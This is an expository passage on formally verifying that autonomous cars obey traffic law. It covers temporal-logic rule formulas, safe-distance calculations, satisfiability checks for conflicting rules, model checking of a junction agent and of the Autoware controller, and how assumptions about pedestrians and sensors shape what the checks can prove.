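Here "safe to return" means that the car has left a safe distance to the vehicle it has passed. Rizaldi and colleagues tested the formula on an overtaking manoeuvre generated by an existing motion planner. The manoeuvre failed because at some moment it was already safe to return but the car was not yet merging. It passed a weaker formula, which requires only that the car merges only when it is safe to return. But a car that stays in the fast lane forever also satisfies the weaker formula. The obvious remedy is to require the car to merge within a few seconds of its becoming safe, and Rizaldi and colleagues mention a logic that can express such a time limit.

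### Working out a safe following distance

According to German legal commentaries, a safe distance must allow the following vehicle to stop without hitting the one in front if that vehicle brakes unexpectedly in an emergency. An engineer can turn this criterion into a formula using school physics.

Let the follower travel at speed v₁ and the leader at v₂, and let them brake at constant rates b₁ and b₂. The follower needs a reaction time t before it starts to brake. Before it comes to rest, it covers v₁t while reacting and v₁²/2b₁ while braking. The leader covers v₂²/2b₂. The follower stops behind the leader if the gap between them at the start is larger than the difference:

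gap > v₁t + v₁²/2b₁ − v₂²/2b₂

Suppose that both cars are doing 30 metres per second (108 km/h), that both can brake at 8 m/s², and that the follower takes one second to react. Each car needs 56.25 metres to brake. These distances cancel out, so the gap must exceed the 30 metres that the follower covers while reacting. Other assumptions about the same two cars at the same speed give very different results:

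| Reaction time | Follower's braking | Leader's braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 30 m |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 41 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 60 m |
| 0.3 s | 10 m/s² | 10.5 m/s² | 11 m |

The third row happens to match the two-second gap that the UK Highway Code recommends. Maierhofer and colleagues used the values in the last row for motorways. These values suit a car with a fast-reacting computer and excellent brakes on a dry road. A car that always keeps a 15-metre gap would pass only with these values.

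The difference between the two cars' braking matters more here than how well they both brake. If a wet road halves the braking of both cars in the first row, the required gap is still 30 metres. But if the leader is doing only 20 metres per second, the required gap is 61 metres in the dry and 92.5 metres in the wet. A cautious engineer would assume weak brakes for the car under examination and strong brakes for the car ahead.

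The formula is flawed because it only compares where the two vehicles stop. Suppose the leader is a lorry that can brake at no more than 5 m/s², while the car behind can brake at 10 m/s² after a one-second reaction. Both start at 30 m/s. The formula gives minus 15 metres, which implies that any gap is safe. But the car gains 2.5 metres on the lorry while it reacts, and another 2.5 metres during the next second, before it becomes slower than the lorry. If it started less than 5 metres behind, it hits the lorry while both are still moving.

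Maierhofer and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the vehicle in front can always brake harder. Rizaldi and colleagues solved it in general by distinguishing five cases according to where the follower would stop and deriving the right bound for each. They then used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their test accepts exactly those distances at which no collision occurs. The proof leaves little doubt about the mathematics, but somebody still has to choose and justify the braking rates and the reaction time.

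The rule also has to allow for other people's driving. If another vehicle cuts in front of the car, the gap may suddenly be too small even though the car did nothing wrong. Maierhofer and colleagues give the car three seconds to restore the gap, another number that no statute contains.

### When caution breaks the law

A car can break the law by driving too cautiously. Google limited its self-driving cars to 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit for safety, and police in California stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. As Prakken recounts, the state's traffic rules forbid driving so slowly as to impede the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless the low speed is necessary for safe operation, because of a gradient, or to comply with the law. No court ruled on the case.

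An off-line check that only included the speed limit would have passed this car. To catch the problem, the normative model also needs a lower bound:

always ( (queue behind and clear road ahead and no safety reason to go slowly) → speed above the minimum )

The "safety reason" is itself a vague term and needs its own policy, as does the minimum. On German motorways, Maierhofer and colleagues treat a car with no slow vehicle ahead of it as impeding traffic if it drives at least 15 metres per second (54 km/h) below the speed it could lawfully and safely do. In a 35 mph (56 km/h) zone, the same margin would allow a car to drive at 3 km/h. A policy should therefore specify which roads its threshold is meant for.

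Dutch law would treat the Google car the same way, since article 5 forbids both danger and obstruction. A speed limit does not help the slow driver, because it prohibits going faster without making every lower speed lawful. The engineer has to find a range of behaviour that violates neither prohibition, and there may be none if the thresholds for danger and obstruction are both too cautious.

Most people accept some conduct that is plainly unlawful, which is why Prakken wants autonomous systems to be rule-guided and not rule-governed. Besides the speeding queue, he mentions crossing on a red pedestrian light at night with no traffic in sight. He points out that such cases require the same reasoning as general legal exceptions. In both, the system has to decide whether the situation falls under a broad category that excuses departing from the rule.

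Despite that similarity, the normative model should include only legal exceptions. If it also included social ones, a pass would no longer mean that the car's behaviour is lawful.

The people responsible should list separately the breaches they are prepared to tolerate, so that they can compare each counterexample with the list. Some of these breaches will turn out to be lawful. Dutch law, for example, lifts the duty to stop at a red light if driving through safely is necessary to get an injured person to hospital quickly. For the rest, a manufacturer is in a weaker position than a driver who follows a speeding queue, because the breach would be a written design decision that every car of that type repeats.

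### Looking for conflicts between rules

Once the rules have numbers in them, engineers can test the rules themselves before they test any car. The usual tool is a satisfiability check, which asks whether any behaviour at all meets a given set of statements. It needs no model of the vehicle. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use it to look for four kinds of fault:

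- Conflict: a situation can arise in which every possible continuation breaks some rule.
- Redundancy: no behaviour breaks this rule while keeping all the others, so the rule adds nothing.
- Excessive restriction: no behaviour keeps all the rules and also does what the system is for.
- Insufficiency: some behaviour keeps all the rules and still does something that the rules were supposed to prevent.

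Whether two rules conflict can depend on timing. In an artificial example, a care robot must open the curtain within 40 minutes of a call for support, but must not open it for 30 minutes after the user asks for it to be opened. If the call comes first and the request ten minutes later, the robot has to open the curtain by minute 40 and also keep it closed until the end of minute 40. If the request comes first, the robot can obey both rules. A person reading the two rules side by side could easily miss this conflict.

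Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including a car that gives way to emergency vehicles and a program that monitors whether a driver is paying attention. Although they had already reviewed the rules by hand, the checks found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of excessive restriction and 38 real gaps. They also reported 6 spurious gaps. The checks took less than a minute per system. The people who wrote the rules and judged the results did not develop the tool, but they were co-authors of the study, so their judgements about which gaps were real deserve some caution. The conflicts are harder to dispute because the tool produces the situation in which each one occurs.

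The same checks would have exposed the faulty junction formulas for the UK Highway Code. The formula for rule 170 is insufficient because a reckless car passes it, and the one for rule 172 is too restrictive because almost any car fails it. However, the tool can only test for the purposes and dangers that its users describe, so somebody has to think of asking about such cars.

The checker also treats every term as a symbol with no meaning. If one rule requires a device to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another requires it to send the user a warning, the checker finds no conflict, because nothing in the rules connects muting with warning. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, had a language model propose such connections, and GPT-4 identified this one. Since language models also propose false connections,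 a program filters out those that contradict each other, and the people who wrote the rules review the rest. For traffic rules, the solver can work out some connections by simple arithmetic, for example when an engineer has defined both "stopped" and "impeding traffic" in terms of speed.

### Replaying recorded traffic

A consistent set of rules may still have little to do with real driving. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore ran their motorway rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each several seconds long and most of them from a set of drone recordings made over German motorways. The share of vehicles that broke each rule was as follows:

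| Rule | Vehicles in breach |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 22.1% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 5.1% |
| Do not pass on the right | 0.8% |
| Do not impede traffic | 0.2% |
| At least one rule | 63.4% |

Such figures could mean that the thresholds are too strict or that drivers break the law. The second is more likely for safe distance, because the calculation used a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, much faster than a human driver can manage. With a more realistic reaction time of one second, the gap needed at 108 km/h rises from 11 to 32 metres, and more vehicles would have failed. The rates for the individual rules add up to only slightly more than the rate for breaking at least one, so hardly any vehicle broke two. Perhaps drivers close behind another vehicle have little opportunity to speed.

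No vehicle broke the rules against stopping, reversing or blocking the emergency lane. Because the recordings contained no congestion and nobody tried to stop or reverse, this result shows only that the formulas do not raise false alarms in ordinary traffic.

The junction study has the same problem, though less obviously. About 90% of the recorded vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, which requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line. But most of them never passed a stop sign, so they could not break the rule. Among those that did pass one, the share of violations must have been well above 10%. Maierhofer and colleagues report that the drivers who broke the rule mostly rolled through at low speed, and that some stopped on the line or just past it. They also built test scenes by hand for situations missing from the recordings, such as a car running a red light.

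Engineers have some justification for adjusting a threshold until most human drivers pass when the legal term is vague, because the ordinary practice of careful drivers is evidence of what "reasonable" means. This is much harder to defend when the term is precise. A driver who rolls past a stop sign has not stopped, however many others do the same. The three-second minimum for a stop is different because the engineers chose that figure, and a driver who stops properly for one second may well have done all that the law requires.

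### Lawyers and language models

Lawyers have to judge whether a threshold is legally acceptable, but they cannot be expected to read temporal logic. Before writing a formula, Maierhofer and colleagues combine the statute, court decisions and commentaries into a concrete sentence in ordinary language that lawyers can assess. Legal scholars at the University of Würzburg gave feedback for the junction rules. Manas and colleagues describe a similar method by McLachlan and co-workers, which translates legal text into structured English and then into Boolean logic, with diagrams that both engineers and lawyers can follow.

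This kind of review can catch a bad threshold but not a bad formula. The motorway rules contain an example. According to the sentence, a car must not brake abruptly without reason. The printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form

unnecessary braking ↔ ( braking → (braking too hard for the situation) )

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so a car that is not braking counts as braking unnecessarily. The arrow inside the brackets should be an "and". The program that produced the results evidently used a correct version, since 95% of vehicles passed. A lawyer who approved the sentence could not have noticed the mistake, but a satisfiability check on whether a car may drive at a constant speed would find it.

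Language models can now write first drafts of such formulas, but they could easily make errors of this sort. A reviewer should check whether a draft is equivalent to an expert's version rather than how closely the text matches, because the same meaning can be written in different ways and one misplaced bracket can change it. A satisfiability check can settle this by searching for a behaviour that satisfies one formula and breaks the other. If such a behaviour exists, the engineer can show it to a lawyer as a short traffic scene and ask whether the driver has broken the law.

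## Modelling how the system makes decisions

Checking a precise rule requires an equally precise description of the car. A few sentences described the car in the traffic-light example, but a real self-driving car runs a great deal of software. Typically, one part turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, another decides what to do and plans a path, and a third works out the steering and braking needed to follow that path. The deciding part suits model checking best because it chooses among a limited number of options, such as waiting or entering a junction. Transition systems describe such choices well, and researchers use them widely. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 181 papers published since 2007. Of these, 130 used model checking and 117 described the system by its states and the transitions between them.

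An engineer can obtain a checkable version of the decision-maker by drawing a model by hand, writing the decision-maker in a language whose programs a checker can search directly, or extracting a model from existing code.

An engineer can draw a model by hand before any code exists, and can keep the search fast by leaving out whatever seems irrelevant to the rule. But nothing guarantees that the program that eventually drives the car will match the model. A programmer may misread the model, or later change the code without updating it.

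A checkable programming language avoids this copying step. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains that the checker then works on the same code the robot will run and, being off-line, does not slow the robot down. However, developers have to use a specialist language, the search is slow, and the language usually covers only high-level decisions. In the robot described in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022), the decision-making program is one of several modules, and checking it shows only that it meets its guarantees to the others.

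Extracting a model is attractive to a manufacturer that already has the code, as engineers at Bosch and Cariad did for a motorway planner. The extraction has to simplify the code and may drop the detail that causes a violation. Language models can now attempt the translation. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) tested them on translating Python programs into TLA+, a specification language with its own model checker. When the prompt contained no examples, several small language models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, almost never produced a runnable result at the first attempt, while stronger ones did much better. A translation that runs may still describe a different program, so the study also compared the states the translation reached with those of a reference version.

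### A junction drawn as timed automata

Alves and colleagues used two of these methods on the same imaginary car: they drew its behaviour by hand and also wrote it as a checkable program. The study is an early proof of concept. It covers rules 170 to 172 of the Highway Code and a single vehicle, without speed, trajectory or collision avoidance. The junction is a grid of nine squares. (The paper's list of limitations calls it 9 × 9, but the layout is three by three.)

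The model consists of timed automata, whose clocks all run at the same rate. A step can reset a clock to zero. Conditions on the clocks determine when the car may take a step and how long it may remain in a state.

The car is initially away from the junction. When it arrives, it receives a signal identifying the sign, its clock starts, and it watches for road users. If somebody is crossing, it waits and then watches again. If nobody is, it checks for a safe gap. If there is a gap, it enters the junction. Otherwise, it waits and then watches again. Four other kinds of automaton represent the junction, the sign, the gap and the road users.

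The clock may read from 0 to 3 units while the car is watching, 1 to 5 while it is waiting and 2 to 4 while it is checking for a gap. The car cannot enter the junction before the clock reaches 2. Alves and colleagues chose these limits, none of which comes from the Highway Code, because a driver has to look in two directions at a T-junction and three at a crossroads, and then needs a little time to act.

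UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, proved 18 properties in at most 0.01 seconds each. Some are much more relevant to the law than others. The most relevant, proved for one, two and three road users, is that whenever somebody is crossing, the car has not entered. Another, also proved three times, is that while the car is watching, a road user is either crossing or away. This would be true however the car behaved, because road users in the model have only those two states.

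Four properties confirm that the clock stays within its limits. Alves and colleagues conclude that the limits are reasonable and could become recommendations for a digital Highway Code. But the check shows only that the automaton stays within the limits its designers chose. If they had let the car wait for up to 50 units and changed the property to match, the check would presumably have passed as well.

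The main property also depends on cooperative road users. It would fail if a pedestrian could step out after the car had entered the junction, so the model must exclude this. The junction automaton always sends the car correct information about who is crossing, so the modelled car cannot be wrong about this.

### The same car as an agent program

The program is written in Gwendolen, a language for belief-desire-intention agents. Such an agent stores beliefs (statements about the world), desires (states of affairs it may try to bring about) and intentions (the ones it has committed itself to pursuing). These are technical terms for data in the program's memory. A false belief is simply an entry that doesn't match the world. The agent acts through plans of the form

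trigger : condition ← actions

One of the plans for the junction amounts to

a safe gap appears : believes that no road user is there ← enter

In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) had already used Gwendolen for a taxi on a grid with fixed obstacles. They checked that when a collision was unavoidable, the taxi chose the obstacle that would damage it least. The junction program applied the same technique to traffic rules.

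The checker, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), runs the agent on a special version of the Java virtual machine that can return to any point where the execution could have gone differently. Random draws determine which sign the car finds, whether a road user is in the way and whether there is a gap. AJPF explores every outcome of these draws.

All 12 properties passed, each in 6 to 10 seconds and over about 700 states. These results cover only one arrangement of road users, with one person in a square the car might enter and two in squares it cannot reach. Alves and colleagues simulated two other arrangements but report no AJPF results for them.

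The most important properties concern the moment of entry. When the car enters, it believes that there is a safe gap and that nobody is there, and it does not believe that a road user is in the way. The positive beliefs matter because a car that never looked would also lack the belief that somebody was in the way.

Two of the 12 properties were meant to show that the agent applies the right combination of rules. With the notation spelled out, one of them is

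(believes there is a sign and believes it has stopped) → always (has the goal of entering under rules 170 and 171)

Because there is no "always" in front of the whole formula, the condition applies only to the start of the run. The car is still away from the junction then and does not believe it has stopped, so the condition is false and the formula is true whatever the car does later. The formula for give-way signs has the same fault.

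In the published code, seeing a stop sign makes the agent add the belief "stopped" and adopt the goal of entering, but the plan contains no action that would stop the car. The study deliberately leaves out driving, so there is no speed to compare with the belief. This is still a problem, because stopping is the first thing that rule 171 requires. All 12 proofs would still be valid if this program controlled a real car that rolled across the line at 20 km/h.

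The published plans also differ from the timed automaton. In the automaton, a car that has had to wait for a gap looks for road users again before it enters. The agent in the plans only keeps checking for a gap, then enters because it still believes that nobody is crossing, even though a pedestrian may have stepped out in the meantime.

Both versions passed all their checks because no property required a fresh look and the two checks ran independently. Alves and colleagues matched the parts of the automaton to parts of the program in a table, but a difference in the order of steps is easy to miss in such a table. The clock limits have no counterpart in the program, so the timing proofs do not apply to the program.

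Deriving the program from the automaton could prevent some of these differences. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) outlines a way to do this, in which a condition on a step in the automaton becomes the condition of a plan, and the state in which the car looks for a gap becomes an action. The result is a sketch of an agent, which a programmer still has to complete.

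### Beliefs and facts

AJPF proves that the car does not enter the junction while it believes somebody is crossing, but not that this belief is correct. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the car can drive into the pedestrian's path without violating any of the properties, even though Rule 170 requires it to give way.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, defend checking the decisions separately. They replace the usual safety property

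always ( not bad )

with

always ( the agent believes (not bad) )

The main reason given for checking only the agent's decisions is that nobody can model the real world completely. A model that attempts it contains many assumptions about how the world behaves, and the people who rely on the proof, or even the modellers, may not notice them. If the checker examines only the decisions, it can give the agent every combination of inputs, including strange ones that a broken sensor could report, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once.

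They also point out that the agent often replaces a human driver or pilot, so it makes sense to ask whether it would decide as a human would on the same information. Control engineers deal with steering and braking, using their own well-established mathematical methods.

Finally, a proof about beliefs can become a proof about the world if the engineer adds an explicit assumption about the sensors. For the junction, the argument would be:

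- Proved by the checker: always ( entering → believes nobody is crossing )
- Assumed about the camera: always ( believes nobody is crossing → nobody is crossing )
- Conclusion: always ( entering → nobody is crossing )

Dennis and colleagues apply this approach to cruise control. Other researchers had already proved that cars in a lane do not collide if they follow certain rules, including one that a car may accelerate only at a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also tries to reach the speed limit and responds to the driver's pedals. A second version follows the Highway Code by keeping to the left lane except when overtaking. Using AJPF, they proved that the first agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe, and that the second changes lanes only if it believes this is safe.

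However, the link to the earlier proof is incomplete. That proof also requires a moving car to brake when the distance is unsafe, whereas a car that kept its speed would satisfy the property about acceleration. The agent has a plan for braking, but it would take another property to show that it always brakes when it has to.

Checking decisions alone can still find real faults. Dennis and colleagues had already tested a satellite controller in simulation and on physical test equipment when AJPF found situations that the program did not handle, such as a repaired thruster being reported broken again. The team then added plans for these situations. The simplest checks on this program took 10 seconds, but one that allowed any of three thrusters to fail took almost 80 minutes.

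The separation seems a sensible division of labour, but no real camera meets the assumption about it. Engineers need an error rate instead, and the effect of errors depends partly on the system's decisions. Suppose the camera misses a crossing pedestrian in one look out of 1,000, a safe gap is available, and the car keeps looking until the junction seems clear. If the pedestrian takes ten looks to cross and the misses are independent, the chance that the car enters too early is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Requiring two clear looks in a row would reduce it to roughly one in 100,000. In practice, the misses would probably not be independent, because a pedestrian who is hard to see in one image is likely to be hard to see in the next.

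Both versions of the car satisfy the same property about beliefs, although one is far safer than the other. Dennis and colleagues recognise the need for probabilities and propose extending their method to sensors that are correct, say, 98% of the time.

### From a verified model to the running program

A hand-drawn model and the agent program can complement each other if someone checks that they agree. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, did this for platoons, in which vehicles automatically follow a leader with a human driver. AJPF took about 12 hours to check the agent program. It showed, for example, that a vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed never starts changing lanes to join a platoon. UPPAAL needed less than three seconds per property for a hand-drawn model of a leader and three other vehicles. It could also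 verify timing, for example that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds.

Kamali and colleagues connected the drawn model to the program by describing the model's behaviour, apart from its timing, in temporal formulas and checking these formulas on the program. They also proved that the separate results hold for the whole system as long as the simplified surroundings include every behaviour of the real ones. The agent code they checked controls the vehicles in their simulator and the real vehicle they were developing.

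But that code lacks two important safety procedures for communication delays, one for keeping the platoon safe during a short delay and one for dissolving it after a long one. They were left out because AJPF could not verify any property of the program with them included.

Most driving software, including the open-source platform Autoware, was not written for a model checker. In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) studied the part of Autoware that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration. Position and speed vary continuously, so Ishii used a proof assistant, KeYmaera X, instead of searching a finite set of states.

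At each step, Ishii's model allows any steering and acceleration that meet certain conditions, rather than reproducing Autoware's method of control. For example, the car's arc must pass close enough to the next target point, and the car must have enough distance left to reach the target speed. A proof about this model therefore applies to every controller that meets the conditions, provided the vehicle moves as the model's equations describe.

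Ishii proved that such a controller keeps the target within a narrow band around the car's arc, and that the car's speed is within the intended range whenever the car is close to the target. He also proved that a moving car with the target ahead of it can always reach the target by some sequence of accelerations, but this does not show that Autoware would choose that sequence.

The next step was to find out whether Autoware meets the conditions. Ishii modified the controller to record its data and ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, in each of two simulators. One is a simple program supplied with Autoware, and the other, AWSIM, models the physics of the vehicle in more detail. He then divided the logs into between 2,000 and 3,000 short stretches per simulator, each leading to a target point, and checked the conditions in each stretch. With a tolerance of 0.2 metres in position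 and 0.8 metres per second in speed, the results were:

| Stretches of driving | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions met, target reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Conditions met, target missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Conditions not met at the start | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Conditions broken later, target reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Conditions broken later, target missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Whenever Autoware met the conditions, it reached the target. This is useful evidence, since the proof alone does not guarantee it. But about one stretch in six in the simple simulator, and more than one in five in AWSIM, did not meet the conditions. The car may still have driven well on those stretches, but the proof gives no assurance that it did. When Ishii reduced the position tolerance to 5 centimetres, the share of stretches that met the conditions and reached the target fell to 64% in the simple simulator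 and 44% in AWSIM.

The logs also contained behaviour that an engineer might not have put into a model. The controller's settings limited acceleration and braking commands to 1 m/s², but Ishii had to allow 1.5 m/s² in the model because the recorded values were sometimes higher, with a few reaching about 2.5 m/s². An engineer who relied on the settings would have proved results for a car that accelerated and braked more gently than the real one.

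In addition, 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM produced no logs because planning or control failed. Ishii excluded these tasks, which is reasonable when measuring how accurately the car follows a path, but somebody deciding whether to allow the car on the road would want to know about the failures first. Ishii could not determine the exact cause of the failures in AWSIM.

Ishii estimates that Autoware reaches its target positions to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and its target speeds to within about 0.8 metres per second. The study involves no traffic rules or other vehicles, but errors of this size could make a car break the law. If the planner aims for exactly the speed limit, the car may exceed it by nearly 3 km/h, and if it aims to stop exactly at the line, the car may stop some 40 centimetres past it. An engineer who checks only the planner's decisions should use stricter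 limits than the law's to leave room for these errors. A real vehicle may need a larger margin, since these figures come from simulators and the car was less accurate in the more realistic one.

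## Modelling the surroundings and their unpredictable inputs

Whether a car breaks a rule usually depends on other people as well as on its own software. For example, a car fails to give way only if somebody is there to give way to. The checker therefore needs a model of the environment as well as of the car. An engineer has to decide what exists in the environment model, what each thing may do at every step, and what can never happen. Even a check of the decision-maker alone involves such a model. Dennis and colleagues used the most permissive one possible when they let AJPF supply their agent with every combination of inputs.

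How the surroundings are modelled can make a car pass a check it would otherwise fail. For example, the junction model by Alves and colleagues passed its main check only because nobody in the model could step out after the car had entered the junction.

### A pedestrian at the kerb

Suppose that a pedestrian is standing 1.5 metres from the path of an approaching car and may walk or run straight across at any moment. The car takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². The property is that the car never touches the pedestrian while it is moving:

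always ( touching the pedestrian → stationary )

Which cars pass depends on what the model allows the pedestrian to do:

| What the pedestrian may do | Cars that pass |
|---|---|
| Cross at any speed whatever | Only a car that never moves |
| Cross at up to 3 metres per second | Cars that go past at less than 6 km/h |
| Enter the car's path only when the car is at least 10 metres away | Cars doing 30 km/h |

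If the pedestrian's speed has no limit, no car can satisfy the property and still reach the end of the street. A limit of 3 metres per second, a jogging pace, gives the car half a second to react and brake. Its reaction time leaves 0.2 seconds for braking, enough to slow by 1.6 metres per second, or just under 6 km/h. A car that slowed to this speed beside every pedestrian would probably break the law against impeding traffic.

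The last assumption allows normal driving, because a car doing 30 km/h stops in about 7 metres. But if a real pedestrian steps out 5 metres ahead, the car hits them at nearly 20 km/h. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't cover this pedestrian. The limit on pedestrian speed in the second row is also an assumption about people, since a sprinting child can exceed it.

An engineer can make the dependence explicit by writing the assumption into the property:

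(always assumption) → (always rule)

This version is too generous to the car. If one pedestrian steps out too late in the morning, the part before the arrow is false, and the formula is true of a car that runs red lights all afternoon. A stricter version is

rule, weak until the assumption fails

which holds the car to the rule up to the first breach by somebody else. What the car must do after that needs a property of its own, such as braking as hard as it can. The three seconds that Maierhofer and colleagues give a car to restore its distance after another vehicle cuts in are a duty of this kind.

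Assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case the model has no behaviour and every property passes. A simple precaution is to have the checker produce at least one run in which the pedestrian crosses and the car later drives on.

### Assumptions that a court would reject

Dutch liability law gives some guidance on how careless the modelled road users should be. As Prakken summarises it, the owner of a motor vehicle must pay for harm to pedestrians and cyclists unless the accident was due to force majeure, even if the driver broke no traffic rule. A mistake by somebody over 14 counts as force majeure only if it was so improbable that the driver did not have to allow for it. Failing to give way, cycling without a light and suddenly crossing the road are not improbable enough for the courts. They almost never accept the defence for younger children. One court remarked that cycling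 in the dark without a light is not unusual in a large city like Amsterdam, so a suitable environment model may depend on the city.

An owner worried about liability could not rely on the 10-metre assumption, because it excludes the sudden crossing that the courts expect drivers to anticipate. The assumption may be acceptable for checking a narrower rule, such as whether the car stops for people already on a crossing. Prakken suggests that a car might generally expect others to behave more or less as they should, with exceptions for the mistakes that the courts require drivers to foresee. An engineer could build the environment model this way, starting with lawful road users and adding those mistakes.

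### What Prakken's argument needs

Prakken's doubt about off-line checking takes up a single sentence in each of his two papers. Combining both versions and adding the step that he leaves unstated gives this argument:

1. Autonomous systems are becoming more autonomous and have to operate in increasingly complex environments.
2. As a result, nobody can fully predict their input and behaviour.
3. Off-line checking can guarantee lawful behaviour only if somebody can fully predict the input and behaviour.
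4. Off-line checking of such systems is therefore impossible or of limited value.

The argument depends on what "predict" means. If predicting an input means knowing which one will come, the third step is false. Nobody could predict the colours of the traffic light in the first example, but the checker still proved that the car never runs a red light by covering every sequence of colours that the model allowed.

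If predicting means knowing what kinds of input are possible, the third step is much more plausible. But then the second step needs more support than it gets, because people can know very well what might happen next without knowing what will.

Prakken considers an autonomous system's own behaviour unpredictable because programmers give the system general abilities instead of specifying everything it does. A model can leave this behaviour open too, as Ishii's model of Autoware did by allowing any steering and acceleration within certain conditions. It is difficult to show that the real system stays within those conditions, and learned components make this harder.

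So the force of the argument depends on what exactly is unknown about the surroundings.

### Unknown values and unknown order

Model checking is most useful when an engineer knows the range of a quantity but not its value. Suppose a car is 20 metres from a crossing and travels at a constant 10 metres per second, so it arrives in two seconds. A pedestrian is 3 metres from the car's path, which is 2 metres wide. At 3 metres per second, the pedestrian is safely across before the car arrives. At half a metre per second, the car passes well before the pedestrian reaches its path. But at 1.5 metres per second, they arrive together. Testing only the fastest and slowest pedestrians would miss this collision, while a checker that covers the whole range of speeds would find it. If the model allows only a few fixed speeds, however, the dangerous one may lie between them.

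The model can also leave the order of events open. Alves and colleagues' agent doesn't look again for pedestrians after waiting for a gap, but this does harm only if somebody steps out between its last look and the gap appearing. A tester might never try that order, but a checker would find it if the model let pedestrians arrive at any step and the property concerned actual pedestrians instead of the agent's beliefs. Ten events can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, so the search may need a lot of computation even though many of these orders share states.

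### Unknown frequencies

Ordinary model checking gives equal weight to every behaviour the model allows, however rare. If the camera can miss a pedestrian at all, the car fails the check. This is usually too strict to be informative about perception errors, since every camera sometimes misses something and the important question is how often.

Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each step in the transition system. The result is a Markov chain, in which the chances of the next step depend only on the current state. A property can then set a limit, for example that

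P( eventually (entering and somebody crossing) ) ≤ 0.0001

or in words, that the chance of ever entering while somebody is crossing is at most one in 10,000. This form suits the British Automated Vehicles Act better than a plain "always", because the Act asks for an acceptably low risk of committing an infraction.

The checker finds the probability by solving equations. Let m be the chance that the camera misses a crossing pedestrian in one look, and g the chance that the pedestrian has gone before the next look. The car enters as soon as it sees nobody. If x is the chance that it enters too early, then either the first look is a miss, or it isn't, the pedestrian is still there, and the car is back where it started:

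x = m + (1 − m)(1 − g)x

which gives x = m / (m + g − mg). With one miss in 1,000 looks and a pedestrian who takes ten looks on average to cross, the result is about 1%. A larger model has one such equation for each state, and a program such as PRISM solves them together.

The engineer may not know these frequencies. If m could be anything from one in 1,000 to one in 100, x lies between 1% and 9%. Some events, such as whether another driver will brake, may also have no sensible probability. The model can then leave those choices open while keeping probabilities for the rest, which makes it a Markov decision process. The checker calculates the highest probability of a breach over every way of making the open choices. This worst case may be too pessimistic to be of much use.

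A wrong assumption about how errors are related can distort the results more than a wrong error rate. Suppose that the car now enters only after two clear looks in a row. If misses are independent and occur once in 1,000 looks, it enters too early about 9 times in a million encounters. Now suppose that one pedestrian in 100 wears dark clothes, and that the camera misses such a person in one look out of ten and never misses anybody else. The average is still one miss in 1,000 looks, but the car enters too early about 770 times in a million, roughly 85 times as often. If the supplier quotes only the average error rate, the engineer cannot tell which of these models to use.

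### Events for which the model has no variable

The checker cannot find a breach that the model cannot represent. If the environment model contains vehicles and pedestrians but no police officers, nobody in it ever gives an instruction, so every car obeys article 82 of the Dutch regulations, which requires road users to follow such instructions. The checker reports a pass, and the engineer cannot tell from the result that the rule was never tested. Prakken's conclusion is right here, because a more thorough search of the same model would not help.

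Real software has had the same gap. According to a 2014 magazine article cited by Prakken, Google's car then detected pedestrians as moving, column-shaped blurs of pixels. It could avoid hitting an officer who was waving for traffic to stop, but it could not distinguish the officer from any other pedestrian.

Other Dutch rules depend on distinctions that a simple traffic model lacks. Road users must not cut across a military column or a motorised funeral procession, and drivers must give way to people who move with difficulty. A model with only one type of vehicle cannot represent the first rule. Even a model with several types may not be enough, because whether a car belongs to a funeral procession depends on the cars around it.

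Such gaps are avoidable because the missing terms are in the legislation. An engineer can go through the normative model and make sure that the environment model contains something corresponding to each term. This seems feasible for a body of law as small as the Dutch traffic rules. The engineer can also use the checker to find a run in which a funeral procession crosses the car's route, to confirm that the rule has something to apply to.

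The car may fail to recognise an object even if the model includes it. The model therefore needs two variables, one for what is there and one for what the car detects. Manas and colleagues mention that subtle changes to an image can make a neural network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. If the model allows any sign to be mistaken for any other, every car fails the check, just as every moving car failed when the pedestrian could cross at any speed. Excluding these mistakes from the model would avoid this, but the proof would then not cover them.

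A promising compromise is conformal prediction, which Manas and colleagues also survey. The perception software reports a set of labels instead of one, built so that it contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The checker could then treat every label in the set as possible. Large sets would make the car too cautious, but one method shrank them by up to 80% while keeping the chosen probability, using knowledge about how objects, locations and actions go together. The guarantee holds only if the car encounters the same mix of scenes that engineers used to calibrate the method, and it doesn't cover an object unlike anything in the calibration data.

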